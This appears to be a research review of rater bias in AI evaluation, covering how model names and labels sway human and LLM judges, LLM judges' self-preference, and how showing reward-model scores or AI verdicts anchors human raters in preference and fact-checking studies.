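In an open arena, raters would see names such as GPT-5 and Claude and expect different things from each system. No published experiment seems to have given human raters the same two responses with the models' names hidden, shown correctly and swapped. D measures what people think of AI in general, so it can't substitute for that experiment.

The closest experiment tests whether the way a model is described beforehand changes what people think of it after using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 Americans each a chatbot that ran on one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (versions of Claude 3, 3.5 and 4). Before using the chatbot, each participant saw a page that introduced it with a model name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and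 creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model from the same company for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

Before using the chatbot, people who had read a page describing a better model than they were getting expected its intelligence to be 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while people who had read about a worse one expected 4.79. The participants then used the chatbot to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Afterward the gap had narrowed, but the first group still gave higher ratings, even though that group had used weaker models on average.

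The quality of what people produced depended on the model they were really using, not on the page. Participants' opinions of the model changed according to whether they felt it had met expectations, not according to the quality of the work. That link is partly to be expected, since a person who has just called the model disappointing is likely to rate it lower a few minutes later, but Morabito and colleagues treat met expectations and change in opinion as distinct measures.

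Morabito and colleagues conclude that votes like Arena's partly measure expectations, and that any evaluation based on users' judgments should hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. Their data support this for opinions of a whole model, but are weaker evidence about votes on single responses, because each participant used one model and never compared it with another. The page also combined the name with scores, so the name alone may account for only part of the effect. No participant saw a GPT model under a Claude name, and the researchers note that the reputations of particular models remain untested.

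Their experiment also shows that what people believe about a model can change how they prompt it, an effect that a simple name term, L, would miss. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a strong model sent more and shorter messages, and mostly gave orders. People who thought they had a weak one wrote longer messages and worked with it more as a partner. If an arena showed the names before users typed their prompts, the names would change what users asked as well as how they judged the answers. Having other people rate the same conversations with the names hidden would remove only the effect on judgment.

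A model's country of origin is also part of its reputation. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half read that the chatbot was "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and the other half read that it was "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

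Before the debate, people had less of the trust they would place in a person, such as trust in honesty and good intentions, in the supposedly Chinese model, but they thought it just as capable. After the debate, opinions on the topic had changed by about the same amount in both groups, and further statistical tests largely supported the absence of an effect. Again, the label affected opinions of the source but not opinions on the topic. Liu and colleagues invented both model names, so their result can't show how much a famous name affects people's opinions.

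The dispute over GPT-5 and GPT-4o in August 2025 was an opportunity to measure this, and an anonymous developer built a website where people could compare the two models blind. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two unnamed responses in each, and learned at the end which model they had preferred. The developer used the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, and told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they would be too easy to tell apart. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

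These blind votes are weak evidence about either model. Nobody published the number of participants or the total votes, and people who post their results may differ from those who don't, for instance because the result surprised them. The instruction to be brief also removed some of what GPT-4o's admirers liked, such as its longer and warmer replies. Most importantly, the votes can't show whether seeing the models' names would have changed the result, because no group of visitors voted with the names shown.

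More careful blind comparisons also put the two models close together. Surge AI's raters slightly preferred GPT-4o in personal conversations. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters compared replies to people who had asked for advice on Reddit. They scored GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality but ranked the two about equally overall. The August 2025 protests could make GPT-4o's lead look much larger among people who knew the models' names, but the protesters weren't a random sample, and they were comparing products they used every day.

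The other example people might cite is *When branding removed, GPT fans often prefer Bard responses*, from Pulse Labs, a company that sells user research. Google has since renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. Pulse Labs gives no sample size, method or percentages. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't establish a brand effect. If the two chatbots were equally good, GPT fans who couldn't see the names would choose Bard's response about half the time, which could be described as "often". Testing for a brand effect also requires the same fans' votes on the same responses with the brands visible.

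The missing experiment would need relatively few votes. If one of two equally good models has a name worth 50 points more than the other's, it wins 57% of the votes with true names and 43% with swapped ones. About 190 votes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing true names with hidden ones would take about 760 votes per group, because the gap is only half as large. Detecting a 10-point advantage would take about 4,700 votes per group even with swapped names, which is still a small number for a public arena. These figures assume independent votes, so an experiment in which each person votes many times would need more. The experiment would also have to mislead some raters and tell them so afterward, as Morabito and colleagues did.

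An average could still hide strong reactions to the names. If half the raters are loyal to one company and half to its rival, their loyalties may cancel out, and the true and swapped groups would give the same result. The ranking would then be about right, but many individual votes would reflect loyalty, and a reward model trained on them would learn less from each vote. Researchers could detect this by asking raters which company's models they prefer before showing them any responses, then estimating the effect of the names separately for each company's supporters.

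## How language models rate when the author is named

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, mainly because they are fast and cheap. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, collected 25,920 ratings from three leading models for $47.66, about a fifth of a cent each. A developer who tests several models on thousands of questions could hardly afford to pay people to read all the answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite a review of medical AI testing that found OpenAI's models were the most common raters.

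A language model often rates its own responses, which human raters seldom do. Authorship can then affect the rating in two ways. The prompt may contain a label, such as a model's name, the words "your own answer" or a filename that reveals the author. Even without a label, the model may rate a response higher because the text resembles what it would have written, whether or not it could name the author. Hiding the names doesn't prevent this second effect.

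### Model names as labels

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model names affect how language models judge responses. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten blog titles. The same three models then chose the best post for each title with no names shown, with the true names, and with two different sets of false names. No one seems to have run this kind of comparison with people as the raters.

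The table shows the share of votes that each model gave to its own posts. A model that chose at random would give its own posts a third of its votes.

| Rater | No names | True names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |

When no names were shown, each model somewhat favored its own posts. Gemini almost never chose its own posts when they were labeled "Gemini", but chose them about half the time when they were labeled "Claude". Posts written by Claude and ChatGPT also did worse under the name "Gemini". The reputations of the names explain these results better than self-preference, which can't account for Gemini marking down posts with its own name.

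Saraf and colleagues also claim that raters favored posts they believed to be their own, but the paper's examples don't support this. Gemini's 51% went to posts labeled as Claude's, and Claude's 54% went to posts labeled as ChatGPT's.

They report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in these votes, although the largest shift described in their written results is about 42 points, from 60% to 18.5%. The raters also scored each post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, and those scores moved by at most 12 points out of 100. Votes can shift more than scores because, when two posts are nearly equal, a small change in how a rater scores them is enough to change which one it calls best. Arena-style rankings count choices, so they would be exposed to the larger effect.

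The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, and Saraf and colleagues give no confidence intervals. ChatGPT gave 1.34% of its votes to Gemini's posts under true names. That share can't come from ten votes, so each model must have voted many times on the same ten titles. Repeated votes reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't show how it would judge other titles.

### "Your own" and "another model's"

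A rater that sees a model's name can infer the model's reputation. If the rater knows its own name, which isn't guaranteed, it can also tell whether it wrote the text itself.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two model names beside each. On the public chat sites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the words in their own favor 87% to 98% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers reached GPT-4o through its API, where GPT-4o favored itself 51% of the time when paired with Claude and 53% when paired with Gemini.

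GPT-4o probably favors its own name more on the chat site than through the API because only the chat site's system prompt tells it that it is ChatGPT. When Lehr and colleagues added a line saying this, GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's 94% of the time. When the line said it was Gemini, it favored its true name 0.2% of the time. Models also favored an invented name, Kingo, when the prompt told them it was theirs.

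The result comes from matching names to words rather than rating responses, but it still matters for rating experiments because most of them run through APIs. A rater that doesn't identify itself as Gemini has no reason to treat a post by "Gemini" as its own, which may be part of why Gemini rated posts under its own name so harshly. Saraf and colleagues don't say whether they told the raters which models they were.

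Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, left out model names so that reputations could not affect the ratings. Ten models each chose, 30 times, the 20 most useful story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Because every selection came from the same list of prewritten sentences, no model's phrasing could influence the ratings.

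For each rater, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections, one made by the rater and one by another model, that the rater had scored almost equally without labels. The rater then scored each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "your own selection" label. Who had really chosen the elements made practically no difference, since selections labeled as the rater's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false.

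All ten models scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, six raised the score for "own" and lowered it for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it for "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered it for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered it for both. On average across the ten models, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted about 0.28. A rater told only that someone else wrote a text may therefore score it lower.

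The effect was weaker on a more realistic task. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a model outside the group rewrote them all in one style. The "own" label raised the scores for overall quality, novelty and excitement by about 0.2 points each on a ten-point scale and lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

Some systems label the author by design. A program that asks a model to grade and then improve its own draft has to identify the draft, in some form, as the model's own.

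### The same document under different filenames

Popov tested a subtler label, the filename. He used four texts he had written: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an exam question and part of a popular book. He asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was neutral or ended in "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini". Each model rated every combination of text and filename 152 times. Popov registered his hypotheses in advance.

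The filenames changed scores little on average. Compared with a neutral filename or Sergey's name, the AI filenames lowered the average score from GPT by 0.09 points and from Gemini by 0.20, and raised the score from Claude by 0.12. No model strongly preferred its own name to its rivals' names. Gemini scored its own name 0.05 points higher than its rivals' names, while GPT scored its own 0.04 lower and Claude 0.10 lower.

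The effect of the name on Claude's scores was small on average but varied widely between texts. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but the book extract 0.56 lower and the chess article 0.49 lower. Its scores for the best and worst of the four texts were only 1.9 points apart, so a filename could change a text's score by a substantial part of that gap. The effect of a person's name also varied by text. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but the book extract 0.35 points lower.

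Popov's first study used only four texts by one person, so he ran a second on 90 texts that the three models had written, and added two filenames. All three raters scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename credited an AI rather than a person, a small bias in the same direction as people's preference for human authors. He also estimated that a little over 60% of the variation due to filenames was consistent from text to text for GPT and Gemini, but less than 20% was for Claude.

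This makes label effects hard to correct afterward. The name term L gives each name one fixed number of points. For Claude, that would remove less than a fifth of the variation, whereas hiding the filename removes all of it.

The way the text reaches the model also seems to matter. Popov checked this using only the exam answer. When he pasted it into a prompt through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude scored it 3.56 under a neutral filename and 4.25 under one naming Claude. In Anthropic's own software, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58, and when he uploaded the text there as a file, they were 4.77 and 4.49. The check used one text and one rater, so it doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that a label effect measured in one program may not carry over to another.

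### One model's summaries under two labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had one language model write two summaries of each document. They labeled summary 1 "LLM", for large language model, and summary 2 "TradML", for older programs that build a summary by copying sentences. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

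Five small open models then judged which summary was better in each of 1,000 pairs. Without the labels, each model chose summary 1 between 46% and 55% of the time. With the labels, three models chose it every time, and the other two chose it 86% and 75% of the time.

The other conditions cast doubt on this apparent strong preference for text by language models. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that summary 2 became the "LLM" one, the raters still chose summary 1 between 75% and 100% of the time. When they attached badges that said nothing about quality, four raters mostly chose summary 1 and the fifth mostly chose summary 2. Adding any label may have pushed these small models toward one position. Tapwal and colleagues say they randomized the order, but one model wrote both summaries, so there is no other obvious reason for raters to keep choosing the first.

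The paper is also inconsistent here, because a separate breakdown for pairs written by the same model shows votes moving toward summary 2 after the swap. The experiment shows that labels can change a small model's choices, but not that those choices follow the content of the labels.

The researchers also tried to reduce the labels' effect on the raters. Telling the raters to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing made the effect worse, and the labels then changed 55% to 71% of the choices. Having the rater write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries using only those notes, worked much better. The rater then called 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs ties, much as the two people did, and the labels changed its choices by one percentage point at most.

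### Why showing names can leave self-preference unchanged

Ansari and colleagues found almost no effect of names on self-preference. They had eight models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked on the medical platform OpenEvidence. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question from 1 (best) to 8, seeing them without names and in random order.

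A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best one. To allow for this, the researchers compared different raters' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

The result is positive if a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. The table's last column gives the published values, which include a correction for order. The two columns before it are calculated from the published win rates and average ranks without this correction, so they can differ slightly.

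| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.67 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.65 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.07 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.61 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.47 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.03 | +0.32 |

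All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 favored its own less than the GPT models did, but the other raters already put its answers in about second place, so it could raise them by only about one place.

For 200 of the questions, the models ranked the same answers again with each author's name attached. Average self-preference fell by 0.094 places, from +1.240 without names to about +1.15 with them (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.148 to −0.040). The drop is about 8% of the blind effect, whereas one might expect names to increase self-preference.

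Hiding names can remove only the bias that the names cause. In this experiment, the models favored their own answers by 1.24 places even when they saw no names, so the cause had to be in the answers. Showing the names did not increase this self-preference, so hiding them would not have reduced it.

Names may still matter to these raters. Suppose that every model moves an answer up by half a place when it sees the name "Claude Opus 5". The rank from Claude and the average rank from the other seven both improve by half a place, so the difference between them, which is the measure of self-preference, stays the same. The measure therefore can't detect a reputation that all raters share, and Saraf and colleagues seem to have found a reputation of this kind. Showing the names could have changed the ranking of the eight models considerably without changing self-preference.

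Shared reputations might explain the small decrease. If all the raters rely partly on the same names, their rankings become more alike, which narrows the gap between how a model ranks its own answer and how the others rank it. Ansari and colleagues didn't test this.

Popov's second study supports the view that most self-preference comes from the text rather than the named author. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts by its own company's model 0.34 points higher than expected from each rater's overall strictness and each writer's overall quality. Gemini scored its own company's texts 0.55 points higher. Labeling these texts with the rater's own name instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own company's texts 0.28 points lower than expected, so self-preference isn't universal.

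### Quality, strictness and taste

The models can't all be right about their own answers. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished having physicians review the answers, so nobody knows the true order, but in any order the ranks of eight answers must add up to 36 (1 + 2 + … + 8). The average ranks that the models gave themselves add up to about 27.5, so on average they placed their own answers about one position too high. This doesn't show which models overrated their answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol could still be right about its own while the others are wrong.

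Differences in strictness between raters can also look like self-preference, or hide it. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of their competitors, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other raters did on a five-point scale. It seems to score everything strictly, but its own work less strictly than the rest. Ranks avoid this problem because even a strict rater has to put some answer first.

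A model that gives nearly everything the same score can seem to favor itself, because it doesn't mark down its own weak work as more discerning raters do. Before the label test, Chae and colleagues had all ten models rate the story selections without labels, and seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. After allowing for each rater's strictness and each selection's quality, the researchers still found a small self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same scores.

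The same distortion could explain the Qwen models' small self-preference in the medical test. Their answers were the weakest, so a careless rater's small ranking errors would tend to move them up. It can't explain the results of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, because it would move a strong model's answers down.

Chae and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to raters' uncertainty about quality, and they suspect that much of the rest is also an artifact of measurement. Their own blind result supports this for story selections, which differed enough between models that a simple program could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the result probably doesn't extend to ordinary responses, because the selections contained none of the models' own sentences. The medical answers and Popov's 90 texts did,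 and in both, self-preference remained after the researchers had allowed for strictness and quality.

The remaining explanation is that a model has learned to treat certain qualities as good, so it writes answers with those qualities and rewards them when it rates. It can do this without knowing who wrote the text. Two medical results fit this. Models ranked the answers of their company's two models 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, about the same as the preference for their own answers alone, although this average includes each model's rating of itself. When the researchers removed the list of criteria and asked only for overall quality, self-preference stayed at 1.26 places, so the criteria hadn't caused it.

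A taste for longer answers doesn't seem to explain why models favor their own. All the raters liked longer answers, and doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places. But models favored their own medical answers less when those answers were longer than usual, while in a second test, with simulated doctor-patient conversations, they favored their longer ones more.

If taste is the cause, the simplest remedy is to change the raters. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers moves GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. This correction is incomplete because Sol's sister model Terra may share its taste, and a model that puts its own answer first also pushes every other answer down. The distortion would be far larger if GPT-5.6 Sol were the only rater, since its answers would rank near the top instead of in the middle.

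### Names inside a team of raters

When several language models see one another's ratings, model names can leak in more than one place. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied TRUST, a system he works on that rates political statements. Three models score the quality of a statement's argument, its respect for opponents and its emotional appeal. One model takes a critical view, one a balanced view and one a charitable view. If their scores differ too much, each model sees the names, scores and reasons of the other two and may change its own scores. All three also receive notes from a fact-checking model, labelled with its name.

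Dietrich measured how far the scores moved toward those of the other two raters, in points on a scale from −2 to +2. He did not measure whether a model prefers its own text. He tested three teams, each made up of copies of one model (Claude, Gemini or GPT), and one mixed team, on 30 statements with five runs each.

Hiding the names of the other raters changed the movement by less than 0.02 points in every team. Hiding the fact-checker's name as well reduced the movement by 0.03 points for the Claude team, 0.04 for Gemini and 0.09 for GPT, and increased it by 0.03 for the mixed team. Dietrich concludes that the two sources of names have opposite effects, and that hiding only one conceals a real bias.

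His data are too noisy to support this. He acknowledges that none of the differences is statistically significant. He ran the condition with all names visible twice, once for each comparison, and the two runs differed by 0.01 to 0.06 points although nothing had changed. Most of the supposed effects of names are about that size. Removing names from every part of such a system is still sensible, because it takes little effort and a name left visible in one part can reveal a name hidden in another.

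Even with every name hidden, scores moved toward the other raters' scores by 0.21 points in the Claude team and 0.57 in the GPT team, much more than any effect of the names. Some of this may be chance, since an unusually high or low first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Dietrich had no group that scored twice without seeing the others' work. But the raters could also see the other scores and the reasons for them, which hiding names does not change.

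## Hiding the assisting model's scores and drafts

A score can sway raters even if they don't know where it came from. The score most likely to be available comes from the developer's existing reward model. A rater who sees 2.1 beside one response and 0.8 beside the other knows which one the model scored higher before reading either. Any anchoring on these scores then biases the rater toward the existing model's ranking on every pair.

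### How a displayed score gets into the next reward model

Suppose a reward model picks the same response as independent raters on 70% of pairs. The developer starts displaying its scores, and raters copy them on 30% of pairs and judge the rest as before. Agreement is complete on the copied pairs and still 70% on the others, so the developer measures

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

The reward model's agreement with raters has risen from 70% to 79%, although the model hasn't changed, and a developer could easily mistake this for progress. If the model agrees with independent raters on a share a of pairs and raters copy its scores on a share c, measured agreement is c + (1 − c)a. If raters copied every score, agreement would be 100% however bad the model was.

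The ratings that disagree with a reward model are the ones that can correct it, and in this example copying cuts them from 30% of pairs to 21%. The damage is worse where the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a model might always score the longer answer higher on some kind of question, while 60% of independent raters prefer the shorter one. If 30% of raters copy the score, the shorter answer gets only 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, of the votes, and a new reward model fitted to these votes will also score longer answers higher. At this rate of copying, the majority vote will go against the model only if more than 71% of raters independently disagree with it (0.5 / 0.7). If the interface then displays the new model's scores, the mistake can persist through the next round of ratings.

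*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if raters' working conditions shift their ratings, a reward model trained on those ratings can absorb the shift. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable risk and doesn't claim that it has affected any particular deployed model.

### How often people take a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of inflation on a different task. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Prolific workers marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust, each excerpt contained. Five workers read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw a language model's suggested themes, and others worked without suggestions.

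The researchers then graded the models against the workers' answers. GPT-4's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong answers and missed ones) was 0.47 against the answers of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed the findings about New Yorkers. People working alone found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

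These workers still made an effort when they saw suggestions. They spent an average of 78 seconds per excerpt with suggestions and 54 without, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference. They passed comprehension checks about as often and felt more confident in their answers. A developer who looked only at speed, comprehension checks and raters' confidence would not have noticed a problem.

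Disclosing where the suggestions came from did not help much either. When people worked alone, 40% of GPT-4's themes were chosen by a majority. With suggestions, between 81% and 87% were, in all three displays, including one that attributed the suggestions to AI. The display that highlighted the suggested answers in advance also made people agree more with one another. With that display, 38% of GPT-4's themes were chosen by all five readers, compared with 8% when people worked alone. Much of this agreement came from everyone seeing the same suggestions, although researchers often take agreement between raters as a sign of good data.

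These figures can't be applied directly to preference ratings, because finding themes differs from choosing between two responses and a list of suggestions differs from a reward score. They suggest, though, that copying on 30% of pairs is not an extreme assumption.

### Which parts of a model's help mislead raters

An assisting model can offer more than a score, and some of that other help may be safer to show. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested different kinds of help separately. They asked people recruited on Prolific to judge whether single sentences from the Gemini chatbot's responses to real users were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the correct answers for all 1,918 sentences by majority vote.

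The assisting model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict.

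The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and people working alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore gave those 280 sentences to people and let the model decide the rest. This brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, slightly above the model alone.

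Next they tested what to show the people who judged the difficult sentences. They formed ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the model's help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the model's search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of those nine saw a debate made up of two complete fact-checks, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. The interface warned people that the model could be wrong.

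The table shows how often people were right about the 280 sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from people working alone.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
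| Evidence and reasoning | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict alone | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give the accuracy of people working alone as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits the other figures.

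The last column shows over-reliance, where people follow a wrong verdict and do worse than they would alone. On sentences the model got wrong, people's accuracy was 61.5% when they worked alone and about 45% when they saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The second-to-last column shows under-reliance, as the share of sentences people still got wrong when the model was right. It was 28.7% for people working alone, 20.7% for those who saw the evidence, and 14% for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict.

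Only search results with evidence improved accuracy on the whole set of difficult sentences. They helped when the model was right and did not hurt when it was wrong, perhaps because a wrong verdict can still come with useful quotations. The verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, but at least one of the displays marked "no clear change" in the last column came very close to the significance threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that showing only the verdict is safe. The debate did not lead to over-reliance, but it did not help when the model was right either. It had twice as much text as any other display, and people may have ignored it.

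Hiding the verdict matters most where the model is often wrong, and these results come from sentences that were hard for the model. On easier sentences, its verdict would be right more often, and showing it would do more good. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict would work better than showing only the evidence once the model was right on more than about 74% of sentences. Those gains and losses probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, but Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone where the model was more confident.

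The advantage of evidence on the difficult sentences also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The full display, with verdict and confidence, now made results on the difficult sentences significantly worse. Professional preference raters may be more like these practiced people than like the beginners. People who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them, even in groups that were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

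### The case for showing the model's answer

On other tasks, people would do much worse without the model's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People working alone solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw a model's answer, which the researchers had set to be right on six puzzles out of ten, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Three of these groups also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the image or the model's probabilities for each option, but none of these additions made a detectable difference.

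The researchers had found the same pattern in a smaller experiment, in which 27 people answered each puzzle before seeing anything from the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident, but their accuracy was then 48.8%.

This is reason enough to show the model's answer to someone who needs the puzzle solved. It is a weaker argument for showing scores to preference raters, because people who saw the model's answer did no better than the model, which was right 60% of the time. Using the model's answers directly would have been at least as accurate, without hiring anyone. Developers collect preference ratings to learn what their reward model doesn't already predict, and raters who only match the model can't provide that.

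Cohen and colleagues' third experiment is harder to dismiss. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, better than the model alone, but they corrected only 47.5% of its wrong answers. No group answered the LSAT questions without help, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the answer alone was useful.

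### Why preferences are harder to check than facts

In all of these experiments, the researchers had an answer key, so they could see whether a person who followed the model got a right or wrong answer. Preferences have no answer key, so if a reward model scores response A higher and the rater chooses A, researchers can't tell from the vote whether the rater copied the score or simply liked A better.

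Jain and colleagues say that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference, which would mean that a model that changes a person's vote can't be correcting it. This is true of taste, but a preference rating usually mixes taste with fact. Arena voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo less often than careful graduate students did. The voters had probably overlooked factual errors, and pointing them out would have improved their votes.

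Raters may also have less of a preference to protect than the definition implies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no opinion until asked, then construct one from the available cues. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't test displayed scores, but a number beside each response is an obvious cue for someone with no strong opinion.

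Nobody can tell from one vote whether the rater copied, but a developer can estimate how much copying there is across many votes. One way is to hide the scores from a random half of the raters. If the reward model agrees with 70% of their votes and with 79% of the votes from the other half, the share of copying is

c = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

About 370 independent ratings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The developer could also swap the two scores for some raters, as researchers swapped the labels "human" and "AI". Raters who copied would then choose the response the model scored lower, so agreement with its real scores would fall to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The gap between 79% and 49% equals the share of ratings that were copied, and about 40 ratings per group would be enough to detect it. But swapped scores mislead raters, so the developer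 couldn't use their ratings for training.

Both calculations treat raters as either copying a score or ignoring it, but a rater may instead read the response with the higher score more charitably without copying the score. The estimate still shows how much the scores shift the votes overall.

To check whether the scores move raters' judgments in the right direction, the developer could give a sample of the same pairs to raters who see no scores and have plenty of time to check facts. If showing the scores brings ordinary raters' judgments closer to those of the careful raters, the scores are giving them useful information. If it brings them closer only to the reward model's, the raters are copying the scores. Careful ratings are expensive, but the developer needs them only for a sample.

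### What to show raters, and when

The safest policy is never to show raters the score. The developer can still use it to choose which pairs they rate, for example by sending them pairs where the two responses score almost the same, much as Jain and colleagues sent people the sentences their model was unsure about. This doesn't anchor raters to the score, but the selected pairs are harder than usual, so the developer also needs ratings of randomly chosen pairs to find out how often the reward model agrees with raters in general.

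If raters see nothing from the assisting model, they miss errors it could have pointed out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how many. OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques of other models' answers, then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

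The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and CriticGPT sometimes invented problems, which reviewers may have believed. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that raters working alone miss many errors.

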